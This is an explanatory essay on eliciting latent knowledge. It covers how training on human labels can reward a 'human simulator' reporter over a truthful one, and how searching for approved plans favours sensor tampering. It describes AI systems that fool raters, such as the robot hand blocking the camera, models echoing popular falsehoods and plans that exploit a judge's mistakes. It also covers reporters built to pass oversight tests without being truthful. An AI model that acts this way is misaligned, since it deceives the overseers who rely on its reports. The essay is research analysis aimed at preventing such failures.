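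They also let the errors depend on the digit but not on the individual picture, so all pictures of a 1 were equally likely to get a wrong label. They stated that they were modelling an unknown random process, not an adversary. In the vault, the errors occur in particular scenarios, and they all give the same wrong answer because a yes-or-no question has only one. If the tampering is perfect, every label for those scenarios is wrong.

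### 3. Training rewards matching the labels, errors included

The size of this reward can be calculated. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and that the item always shows when its label is wrong, as corrupted memory in the predictor's state might. A common loss for a reporter that outputs probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The reporter loses 1 bit if it gave the label a probability of 50%, 0.029 bits if it gave 98%, and 5.64 bits if it gave 2%.

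A truthful reporter that knows every true answer, and always gives it 98%, loses 285.6 bits on the 9,800 correct labels and 1,128.8 bits on the 200 wrong ones. That comes to about 1,414 bits in total, and the average loss per label is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.141 bits.

No other fixed confidence level does better. At 99.9%, the truthful reporter would lose about 2,007 bits, because it would lose nearly 10 bits on each wrong label. A perfect human simulator assigns almost 100% probability to every label, including the wrong ones, and loses almost nothing.

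A reporter could also tell the truth in general and memorise the 200 exceptions. There are about 2¹⁴⁰⁹ ways to choose 200 items from 10,000, so a list of the exceptions takes about 1,409 bits, which is almost exactly how much memorising them reduces the loss. If we measure how compactly a reporter accounts for the data by adding the length of its description to its loss, memorising the exceptions gains practically nothing.

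A rule that predicts the exceptions may be much shorter than a list of them. In ordinary text, 1,414 bits is about 177 characters, and "People miss thefts that begin with repeated accesses to one memory location" takes fewer than 80. The comparison is only rough, because the English sentence is short only for a reader who already understands the words, and a network may not already represent the corresponding concepts. But the rule's advantage grows with the dataset. With ten million labels and the same error rate, the truthful reporter loses about 1.4 million bits and a list of exceptions is about as long, while the rule stays the same length. More labels of the same kind therefore strengthen the incentive to predict the errors rather than helping to remove them.

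Actual training does not add up description lengths, and a large network can easily memorise 200 exceptions, which would let it fit the training set as well as the simulator does. On new scenarios labelled by the same people, the memorised list would be useless, while the simulator would still have almost no loss. Developers who compare the two models on new human labels would therefore choose the simulator.

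If the errors are random, this incentive disappears. When every item has a 2% chance of a wrong label, nobody can forecast the label better than by giving 98% to the true answer. The simulator and the truthful reporter then give identical outputs and lose the same 1,414 bits. Between these extremes, the simulator's advantage depends on how precisely the items reveal the errors:

| How the 200 errors arise | Expected loss of the truthful reporter | Expected loss of the simulator | Simulator's advantage | Simulator's likelier answer |
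|---|---|---|---|---|
| People always err on 200 recognisable items | 1,414 bits | 0 | 1,414 bits | Wrong on 200 items |
| People err half the time on 400 recognisable items | 1,414 bits | 400 bits | 1,014 bits | Tied on 400 items |
| People err one time in five on 1,000 recognisable items | 1,414 bits | 722 bits | 692 bits | Always right |
| People err one time in 50 on every item | 1,414 bits | 1,414 bits | 0 | Always right |

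When people err one time in five on recognisable items, the simulator gains 692 bits by setting its confidence to 80% on those items and almost 100% on all the others. It has learned where people make mistakes, but its more likely answer is correct on every item, so checking only those answers would not reveal this. Training can therefore reward a model for predicting human errors before any of its own answers are wrong.

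### 4. Nothing in the data marks the errors

Training calculates the loss the same way for wrong and right labels, and every dataset is compatible with a labeler who never errs. Practitioners who clean datasets still look for signs of error, such as labels that conflict with what a network has learned from the rest of the data. Rolnick and colleagues note that such methods often struggle to tell a mislabelled example from a hard one.

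Systematic errors are harder to spot because they may not look out of place. If fifty scenarios contain the same memory trick and all have the label "Yes", they form a regular pattern. Comparing labelers does not help if they all make the same mistake.

If we already had a truthful reporter, we could easily find the errors, which would be the labels on which its loss was 5.64 bits. But the training was meant to produce that reporter. The premise that the errors are unidentifiable holds as long as the labels are the only evidence of the truth, and a few labels known to be correct would weaken it.

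### 5. A model that predicts the errors well does so by modelling the human

A system can reproduce people's mistakes without modelling a person. In a 2015 essay on two kinds of generalization, Christiano imagined two systems for labelling videos. One predicts what label a human would assign, so it reasons *about* a human. The other connects videos directly to descriptions, roughly as our brains do, so it reasons *as* a human does.

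A system that reasons about the human and a system that reasons as a human would both label an ordinary video of an apple correctly. Christiano's test case is a video that contains only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. The first system may answer "apple" because it expects the person to take the money, while the second would see text and no apple. If a powerful search for the videos most certain to be labeled "apple" relied on predictions of the human, it would turn up bribes and threats.

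Christiano thought the outcome would depend on how one searched for a system. A search for simple programs would tend to find one that reasons about the human, because a short program can specify a person and then run a very long computation to work out what that person would say. A search for small circuits would tend to find one that reasons as a human does. Every step of computation adds to a circuit's size, so simulating a person in order to recognise an apple is wasteful.

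For the vault, reasoning as a human does is not safe either. If a hacked camera shows a missing diamond still on the pedestal, a system that interprets footage as people do will answer "Yes", even though it contains no representation of a labeler. Bribing a labeler would not change its answer. The reporter can therefore fail on tampered footage even if the fifth premise is false. The premise adds a prediction about cases, such as bribery, in which people's answers depend on something other than an honest reading of the footage.

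The table compares five things a reporter might have learned from the same labels. In the last column, the footage correctly shows an empty pedestal next to a note offering money for a "Yes", and the labelers would accept the offer.

| What the reporter has learned | New scenario with a familiar kind of tampering | New kind of tampering that fools people | Bribe in the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
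| To translate the predictor's state (direct translator) | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| The truth, plus a list of wrongly labelled items | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| The truth, plus a rule for each familiar kind of mistake | Human's answer | Truth | Truth |
| To interpret footage as a human does | Human's answer | Human's answer | Truth |
| To predict the labeler | Human's answer | Human's answer | Human's answer |

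Copying known errors is much weaker evidence of a model of the person than predicting new ones. Whether training would favour such a model depends partly on how varied the errors are. If a rule for one kind of mistake takes 20 bits to describe, and a model of the person takes 1,000 bits and covers every kind, separate rules are more compact until the data contains 50 kinds of mistake. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the rule that people come to agree with GPT-4 would account for many of the errors without any knowledge of how confirmation bias works.

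Modelling a person might also take fewer than 1,000 bits, because a language model has already learned a great deal about people during pretraining, its initial training on text. If it already contains a good model of how people judge things, it only needs to learn to use that model for this task. But it may also already contain good representations of the facts, which would make the truth easy to learn too.

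### The exchange between Davis and Wentworth

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) presents many of these disagreements as a dialogue between the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Doomimir argues that people who reward an AI for actions that look good will make mistakes, so training pushes the AI to model what earns approval instead of adopting the values its developers intended. Simplicia finds this plausible "as philosophy", but cannot reconcile it with the digit experiment, in which networks performed well with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. She asks why biased ratings would not just make the AI slightly worse, but the dialogue breaks off before Doomimir answers.

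John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, continued Doomimir's side in the comments, citing a claim from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky wrote that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictive explanation of their answers must include those errors. That explanation will also correctly predict high scores for situations that cause people to err. Yudkowsky sees this as a fact about the data, whatever method is used to learn from it. The calculation in bits supports him here, because when errors are predictable, no truthful reporter can match the loss of the best predictor.

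Davis admitted he did not yet properly understand the argument. His main reply was that developers do not search all possible programs for the best predictor. They pretrain a network on text, adjust it with human feedback and stop early, and he thought these details could make a large difference to what it learns. It seemed to him that current language models reason the way people do, rather than reasoning about people.

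Wentworth denied that his argument applied only to perfect learners. He said that it doesn't take great intelligence to work out that offering someone $100 might change their label, and that a system that couldn't do so would lack a basic human ability. He saw no reason for pretraining to steer a model away from raters' mistakes, and expected it to make those mistakes easier to exploit. He also mentioned a robot, trained by people who judged its behaviour on camera, that learned to hold its hand in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

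Davis considered the robot weak evidence about language models because it had learned from scratch by trial and error, whereas a language model starts from human text and changes relatively little afterwards. He also asked why language models did not bribe their raters. When he described the problem to GPT-4, its eight suggestions included incentives for mislabelling, so it could think of the idea.

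Wentworth's answer was that bribes from a language model don't work, because raters know it cannot pay. He expected models to learn subtler ways of getting good ratings, such as repeating a false belief that the raters share or supplying detailed citations that nobody has time to check. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, as long as raters reward the false statement more often than the true one. It fits the evidence that people err in predictable directions. It is also a weaker claim than the bribery example, because a model can learn to repeat a popular falsehood without representing the raters at all.

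The two also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Davis cited a summarisation experiment in which people preferred a model's summaries when training had moved it slightly from its pretrained state, and liked them less when it had moved further. Wentworth objected that the experiment measured success by human preferences, so it could not detect summaries that people wrongly thought were good. He wanted experiments to use an independent standard more accurate than the training labels. His objection applies to any reassuring result that relies on the same raters, but a study's inability to detect this failure is not evidence that it occurred.

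Another commenter pointed out that the networks in the digit experiment had also coped with errors biased towards a particular wrong digit. Wentworth replied that the right digit had still been the most common label, and that when the right and wrong digits were tied, accuracy had fallen from nearly 90% to about 50%. He expected that the networks would have learned to give the wrong answer if the wrong digit had been more common.

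The commenter still disagreed, arguing that marking some 1s as 7s is an error with a short description even when most 1s are labelled correctly, so if Yudkowsky were right, accuracy should have fallen as such errors became more common. Wentworth answered that a network trained on data in which 20% of the 1s are labelled 7 will learn to give 7 a probability of about 20%. The network has learned the error, but a test that counts only its most probable answer will not show this until the wrong label becomes the majority. The same thing happens in the calculation above when people err one time in five on recognisable items. A further reply noted that accuracy in some of the experiments fell while the right label was still the most common, which Wentworth's account does not explain. A likely reason is that networks need more training data as the noise increases, as Rolnick and colleagues documented.

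Another reader's example with playing cards showed that the digit experiment had left out predictable errors. In a simplified version, every card in a deck has a 0 on it, and someone replaces a third of the cards with 1s. If the replacements are random, the best guess for each card is 0, which is also correct for the original deck. If the same number of replacements are made at every third card, a predictor that keeps track of position will learn to say 1 for those cards, and will be wrong about a third of the original deck.

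Wentworth had the stronger argument about the digits, although he thought the experiment had little bearing on the question. Simplicia's other main example, a small network that learned modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock), has even less bearing on labelling errors. It shows that training can find a precise rule that works on new cases, but all the sums in its training data were correct, so predicting the labels and doing the arithmetic were the same task.

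Davis's stronger point was that training need not produce the best predictor of the labels. Nothing in the exchange refutes this, and it matters most for the fifth premise, since a network can reduce its loss by learning a few common mistakes without learning a general model of its raters. Tests on familiar mistakes cannot show which of these it has learned. A better test would use a mistake that people make but that is absent from the training labels, because a model of the raters would reproduce it and a set of rules for familiar mistakes would not.

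## The same problem when every training label is correct

Training on wrong labels rewards a reporter for predicting the labeler, so one remedy is to train only on correct labels. Christiano and colleagues built their central case around this remedy, with people labeling only the scenarios they are confident they understand. The human simulator then has no mistakes to copy, but it still matches every label, so training doesn't penalize it.

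### A tie on the training data

Let S be the *support* of the training data, meaning the set of items that can occur in it. People make no errors on S, so both noise rates are zero there and the mixing equation reduces to

η̃(x) = η(x) for every x in S.

Outside S lies a set H of hard items, such as perfectly tampered footage, where η̃(x) and η(x) differ. The training loss depends only on a reporter's answers to items in S. If the predictor understands those items, the human simulator and the direct translator answer them identically, so they have the same loss however many labels people supply. Christiano and colleagues do not think it obvious which of the two gradient descent would find. (Gradient descent is the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce its loss.)

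Label noise creates a different ambiguity. In the two-world proof, the disputed items occur in training and have labels, so a learner with enough data knows how people answer them but not whether those answers are true. When the labels are free of errors, the disputed items have no labels at all:

| Kind of item | Human answer, η̃(x) | True answer, η(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed item in noisy data | Known | Unknown |
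| Easy item in error-free data | Known | Known, if we trust the labels |
| Hard item absent from error-free data | Unknown | Unknown |

The bottom row weakens the case for expecting a human simulator. Error-free labels don't determine how people would answer hard questions, so they support the simulator no more than the translator. Many other functions also fit the labels. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", but ignore such functions because ordinary training methods would probably avoid them. The human simulator is a more serious alternative to the translator because it is a coherent procedure that a network might learn easily.

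The lower bound on error still holds when the training labels contain no noise. Suppose that hard items make up a fraction ε of the scenarios the reporter is given after training. In one possible world the diamond is safe in every hard item, and in another it is gone in every hard item. Both worlds produce the same training data, so any learner's expected error rates in the two worlds sum to at least ε.

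### The dilemma over hard questions

Developers could add hard questions to the training set, but people would answer some of them wrongly, and those answers would favour the simulator. If developers leave the hard questions out, nothing in the data determines how the reporter will answer them. To avoid both problems, they need correct labels for scenarios that would fool an observer.

Such labels can come from a person who causes the tampering. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted operator who runs the vault, tries to deceive other people, and then labels the outcome. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the outcome "No", so a reporter that simulates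 the observer gets this item wrong.

A reporter could still simulate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter would match the operator's labels whenever the predictor had detected the tampering, and in the remaining cases the direct translator would be wrong too. The two reporters' answers would differ only later, if the AI exploited some fact about transistors that no human knows.

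AI assistants might teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest and capable, but they object that the teaching could be too expensive. Gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than people can, even with assistance, because it does not have to put the knowledge into a form that people understand. They give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which could be far less expensive to train than a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. Since they want a method that adds little to the cost of training the AI, the budget may run out before people understand everything the predictor has learned.

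They also consider letting people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, found by searching over possible changes to their own model. The best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. Someone who used it could then predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

All of these methods enlarge S and shrink H, which is worth doing because the reporter can no longer fail unnoticed in the scenarios that move from H to S. But a reporter that answers truthfully and one that simulates the better-informed human still fit the labels on the enlarged S equally well.

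### Why ARC set labelling errors aside

Christiano and colleagues focus on error-free data for three reasons: they expect they can remove most errors and tolerate the rest, learning the direct translator is hard even without errors, and perfect data is the easier place to start.

Their appendix on data errors describes several ways to reduce or tolerate mistakes. Developers could penalise an answer only if people judge it unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that a reporter gains nothing by predicting arbitrary details of how people answer. This works poorly for single probabilities. If the diamond turns out to be safe, a reporter that gave a 10% chance of safety was not unambiguously worse than one that gave 90%. Developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong. It is acceptable for the critic to leave people unsure about many scenarios, as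 long as they can still label enough others with confidence.

Developers could also find ways to train the reporter with fewer labels. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave the training set free of errors. But some ways of learning from fewer labels could also favour the simulator, for instance by letting the reporter reuse the predictor's information about people. If only a handful of labels cause training to produce the simulator, developers may be able to detect those labels by their unusual influence on the reporter's answers, and then check or discard them.

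The tolerable rate of label errors may shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose the direct translator takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the simulator, and the simulator predicts every wrong label. If we add description length to loss, the translator has the lower total until there are about 130 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000, or about 65 in a dataset of a million. Its advantage in description length is fixed, while each wrong label adds several bits to its loss, so the error rate it can tolerate falls from 1.3% to 0.0065%.

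Keeping only the labels people are confident in also doesn't remove every error. Perfectly tampered footage looks like an easy case, so people will label it confidently. Recchia and colleagues found in their experiment that reading a wrong answer from GPT-4 made people more confident in it. Having a weak AI operate the vault during training protects the labels, but it also excludes the scenarios in which the two reporters differ.

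### Penalties on size and computation

If two reporters have the same training loss L, developers can add a penalty R that depends on how the reporter works, and train it to minimise

L + λR,

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Since L is equal for both reporters, the one with the lower penalty has the lower total. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be lower for the direct translator. For each candidate they tried to construct a predictor that would reverse the order.

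"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first compares the complexity of the two reporters. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's state. Developers could even train a reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, so that the translator would need to locate very few concepts.

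The translator's size, however, depends on the predictor, while the simulator's depends on the human. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, translation may be easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs increasingly complex rules to find the people, but the simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic and cannot be extended indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity.

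A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. The simulator must reason through the human's model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to consult so many of them that answering could take longer than simulating a person.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty, because some human inferences would be extremely slow to simulate. But it is hard to find training questions that require such inferences and that the translator can answer. For example, the simulator would struggle to read an encrypted message, but the predictor probably couldn't read it either. They left open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a large enough speed advantage.

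In the Game of Life example, human observers infer objects from their counts of live cells. To find one of these objects, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that corresponds to it, so the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator needs only the observers' rules, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1". A larger object may require a larger number in the rule, but the rule doesn't become much longer.

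In an invented example, each of five kinds of object occupies an area of n cells. The translator needs one bit for each cell, or 5n bits in total. The simulator needs 10,000 bits for the rules and for the way observers reason, plus log₂ n bits to record the size of each object.

| Area of each object | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 cells | 45 bits | 10,016 bits |
| 45 × 45 cells | 10,125 bits | 10,055 bits |
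| 1,000 × 1,000 cells | 5,000,000 bits | 10,100 bits |

Computation follows the same pattern. The translator has to check every cell, but observers of larger objects presumably use coarser counts, so the computation needed to simulate them grows more slowly than the number of cells.

The comparison assumes that the patterns have no short description. If a large object consists of one small pattern repeated many times, the translator can store that pattern and a rule for repeating it. Christiano and colleagues claim only that translation could become the more complex function. For small objects, a complexity penalty favors the translator by a wide margin.

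### Penalties on where the answers come from

Another approach is to examine which parts of the predictor a reporter uses. The predictor works out events before it forecasts the footage they cause. The human simulator needs the forecast footage, but the direct translator can read the earlier results. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter for depending on *downstream* variables, which the predictor computes late. The penalty counts all the computation behind the variables that the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the earliest variables and computing the rest itself.

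Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft occurs, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether anyone will see the rip.

A more careful robber reverses the order, first making sure that the camera will always show a safe diamond, then stealing the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the first step, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber goes on to take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, the penalty favours a reporter that uses it.

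Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator relies on how one particular predictor uses its variables. It might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, for example, which would produce nonsense in a predictor that used those variables for something else. The simulator needs only the footage and actions, so it would work with any predictor that represented those in the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by containing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsensical answers whenever it detected a different one. That description might be short even for a predictor with very many variables, if a few simple laws govern them all, as in the Game of Life.

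The penalties described so far apply to one answer at a time, but developers can also look for inconsistency across scenarios. If tampering occurs in two scenarios with almost the same actions and footage but is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there has probably worked out what a person would notice. Christiano and colleagues add a subtler test based on their example of the strange memory accesses. A person who sees a safe diamond may think that either the defence worked or someone tampered with the camera, so evidence for one explanation counts against the other. The simulator's answers would show this negative correlation even where the two events are unrelated in the predictor's model.

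A simulator could avoid this penalty by adjusting its answers to remove the correlations. To know which way to adjust them, it has to find out where human judgment differs from the predictor's. Consulting an enormous predictor many times would be slow, but a smaller model might reveal the same human mistakes. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the smaller model is twice the size of the human's model and the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's, so the simulator could consult the smaller model many times and still be faster than the translator. The simulator might even appear more consistent than the translator. But Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and think that some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

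### Reporters that pass a test without telling the truth

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its prize contest, and many were attempts to detect the simulator by its behaviour. One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the simulator's answers depend only on the footage and actions.

A reporter can earn this reward by randomising. It works out how probable each state of the world would seem to a person who had seen the footage. It then picks one according to those probabilities, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the number that determines the result of a simulated coin toss. If a person would give the diamond a 50% chance of being there, the reporter answers "Yes" for about half of the internal states that lead to this footage and "No" for the rest. Its answers vary with the predictor's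 internal state but carry no usable information about the diamond.

Sam Marks instead proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a robber tries ten times to put a screen in front of the camera, each time faster than the last, and the tenth screen goes up between two frames. The simulator would report a missing diamond nine times and a safe one the tenth time, although hardly anything had changed. The translator would give the same answer every time. But this test depends on how the predictor stores information. If it stores a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the facts, and then the translator is the reporter whose answers change abruptly.

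These proposals test for a property that truthful answers have, but that property is easier to produce than the truth. The center considered the randomising reporter a counterexample only where human simulation is already much simpler and faster than translation. If translation is easier than human simulation, there is no reason to expect training to produce a randomising reporter.

### Simplicity and the preferences of irrational people

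Whether the complexity penalty failed depended on the size of the predictor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that simplicity also fails at a related task, without any assumption about size. They asked whether an observer who knows a person's policy π, which is the action the person would take in every situation, could work out what that person wants.

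They describe a person by two components. A reward function R records how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair of components explains the person's behaviour, written as a policy π, if p(R) = π. Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because one possible planner outputs π for every reward function.

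Scientists usually deal with such results by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then describe three trivial explanations of any behaviour:

- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person values exactly the actions they take, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
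- The person dislikes exactly the actions they take, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these trivial pairs is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair that explains the behaviour. The shortest program for that simplest pair can be extended to produce π by applying its planner to its reward function, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the trivial pairs.

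Reversing a person's values adds just as little. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Someone who wants R and pursues it imperfectly therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of R and is systematically bad at getting it. The two explanations have nearly the same complexity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. This is harmless if the theories are used only for prediction, but an AI that acted on the reversed values would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

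The same algebra applies to labels, with the human's answers in place of the policy, the truth in place of the reward function, and the error rates in place of the planner. A person who values exactly what they do corresponds to a labeler who is always right. Replacing η(x) with 1 − η(x), ρ₁(x) with 1 − ρ₀(x), and ρ₀(x) with 1 − ρ₁(x) reverses the truth but leaves η̃(x) unchanged in the mixing equation.

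The usual requirement that the two error rates sum to less than 1 rules out this reversal, because if the original rates satisfy it, the new ones sum to more than 1. Armstrong and Mindermann would call such a requirement a *normative assumption*, a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that cannot come from observation alone. The requirement does not rule out a labeler who is always right, because both error rates are then zero.

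Their result has limits even for preferences. They prove that the trivial explanations are close to the simplest, but only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex. In support, they point out that a realistic account of a person must specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity produces a tie rather than favouring a wrong answer. The proofs also require a "reasonable" programming language, because it is always possible to invent a language in which a favoured explanation is very short.

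Their observer can learn about a person's values only from behaviour, whereas the diamond's location in the vault affects footage, door sensors and the robber's later movements. A predictor trained on all of these may represent the diamond whatever people say about it. The theorem therefore shows that simplicity is not enough when human answers are the only evidence, but it does not show that a simplicity penalty would fail for the direct translator.

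### How much a worst case proves

Most of these counterexamples assume a predictor that is vastly larger than a person's model of the world and uses different concepts. A real predictor may not be like that. If a single artificial neuron records whether the diamond is in the room, translation means reading one number, and almost any preference for small or fast functions will favour translation over simulating a person.

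Christiano and colleagues test training methods through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation, however unlikely, where it fails. They use this standard because a method that works for AI of human ability might fail with little warning soon after AI passes that level, and because simple imaginary cases let them reject bad ideas quickly. The standard is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often any of the defeated methods would fail.

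"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions alone would work, because the predictor has to understand a scenario to forecast it, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to put that understanding into words. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. Such a solution would be much harder to find than a method that works on the models people actually build.

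The case for optimism has a weakness too, because a human simulator could be just as easy to learn if the reporter reuses the predictor's own model of human behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also don't expect the messiness of real networks to help much. They suggest, as a caricature, that a method that fails on a tidy predictor with 10⁹ parameters might not fail on a messy one until it has 10¹².

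"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests protecting a real system at short notice by training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A careful robber might fool a reporter trained with a penalty on downstream variables but not one trained with a penalty on complexity, and only one reporter has to detect the theft. The method would fail if every reporter had learned to simulate people.

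A trained reporter may also fall somewhere between the two types. One prize proposal would compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The center expected that in practice the best compression would resemble direct translation in some places and human imitation in others. A reporter of this mixed kind could answer most hard questions truthfully and still give the answers people would believe on a few.

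## How optimisation raises the rate of labelling errors

A reporter that is wrong about only a few plans may still be dangerous, depending on how the vault's AI chooses which plan to carry out. Label-noise theory assumes that a learner meets the same mix of items after training as during it, and measures the learner's average error rate over that mix. But the vault's AI searches for a plan that a judge approves, rather than carrying out an average one. The judge may be a person or a reporter trained on people's answers. Either may approve a plan because it is good or because they are wrong about it, and the search does not distinguish between these cases.

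### From a 1% error rate to 50%, and then to 98%

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suppose that 1% of plans stop the robber and another 1% tamper with the sensors so that nothing appears to have happened. In the other 98%, the robber takes the diamond and the footage shows it. They use these figures to test reporters for consistency, and concede that 1% is unrealistically high for random actions. With the same figures, selecting only plans where the diamond appears safe would raise the share that tamper with the sensors from 1% to 50%.

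A judge who trusts the footage is wrong about 1% of all plans. But only 2% of plans look safe, and half of those are tampering, so the judge is wrong about 50% of the plans that the vault might carry out. In the notation for noisy labels, the proportion of approved plans that are bad is

P(Y = 0 | Ỹ = 1) = E[ρ₀(x)(1 − η(x))] / E[η̃(x)],

where E is an average over all plans. The numerator is 0.01 and the denominator is 0.02. Rejecting a good plan is also a mistake, but it adds nothing to the numerator, because it never leads the vault to carry out a bad plan.

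More generally, if a judge is wrong about a fraction ε of all plans and approves a fraction s, then at most ε/s of the approved plans are bad. Once s is as small as ε, this limit reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The two-world bound on learning from labels rises in a similar way. The disputed plans are the 2% that look safe, so no learner working from the labels alone can guarantee an average error rate below 1% over all plans. Among the plans that look safe, all are disputed, so the bound is 50%.

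The more plans an AI searches through, the more likely it is to tamper with the sensors. Suppose it draws some plans at random, carries out one that looks safe, and does nothing if none does. The chance of tampering is 1% with one draw, 9% with ten, and 43% with 100, and it approaches 50% as the number of draws grows.

Random mistakes can have the same effect, but they are easier to remove. Suppose that tampering is impossible and the judge simply misreads 1% of plans. Almost all plans fail, so the judge approves about as many bad plans as good ones. If the judge has to approve a plan on three separate readings, only about one approved plan in 10,000 is bad. When tampering is possible, rereading the hacked footage does not help, so half of the approved plans still involve tampering.

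Selection can do more damage when the search finds a feature that goes with tampering. Let X be the strange pattern of memory accesses, with its 49% chance of tampering and 1% chance of a successful defence. To see how this affects the averages, suppose that one plan in 100 has X:

| Plans that the search draws on | Judge's error rate | Plans that look safe | Tampering among those that look safe |
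|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Plans without X | 0.5% | 1.5% | 34% |
| Plans with X | 49% | 50% | 98% |

The judge and the pool of plans stay the same throughout, and only the way plans are chosen from the pool differs. Plans with X are 25 times as likely to look safe as plans in general, so a search that learns which features are associated with approval will favour X. The search can do this without representing tampering as deception.

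The person in the original example is more careful than this judge, and would put the chance of tampering at 50% for any plan that looks safe. This is correct for plans as a whole but far too low for plans with X. If this person refused every plan that seemed less than 90% likely to be safe, they would approve nothing, and the vault would be useless. To approve anything, they would need more evidence about each plan, and the search would then favour plans for which that evidence is misleading.

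### Answering questions and steering a search

The effect depends on what people do with the reporter's answers. Suppose a reporter only answers questions about plans that someone else has chosen for unrelated reasons. If it misses tampering in one such plan in a million, the error may be harmful, but nothing makes it more frequent. Label-noise theory describes this use fairly well if the plans resemble the training data. It fits less well if a thief chooses the plans, because a thief can also look for tampering that the reporter misses.

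If the reporter's answers decide which plan the AI carries out, selection favours plans that exploit the reporter's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues note that using a human simulator in this role would restore the original problem, an incentive to tamper whenever tampering would fool a person. A more accurate reporter has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Christiano and colleagues' careful robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal. They add that the vault's own actions might carry out this kind of tampering, because the reporter would detect any other kind.

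A use between these two is to have a reporter filter plans that already look safe. Suppose it detects 99% of tampering and never rejects a good plan. If half of the safe-looking plans are tampering, the filter reduces the proportion to about 1%. If the search has concentrated on X, there are 49 tampering plans for every good one, and about a third of the plans that pass the filter are still tampering. If the AI also uses each rejection to improve its next proposal, the search is optimising against the filter too, and the AI may end up proposing only the 1% of tampering that the reporter misses.

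A search can also find plans that manipulate the people judging the outcome. An AI that tries to make people satisfied with the future may find it easier to manipulate the people living in that future than to improve their lives. Christiano and colleagues propose having people outside a possible future evaluate it, so that manipulating its inhabitants does not raise its score. This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but the outside evaluators still rely on the AI's answers about what happens in that future.

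### Evidence from training on human approval

An early example is the robot hand that Wentworth mentioned to Davis, from research that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the intended behaviour. A model learned a reward function that explained their choices, and the simulated robot then learned to earn that reward by blocking the camera's view of an object instead of grasping it.

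The researchers were able to fix this because they had noticed the trick. They added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The system selected more comparisons for people to judge where its predictions about which clip was better were least certain. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it may miss clips for which the predictions are confident and wrong.

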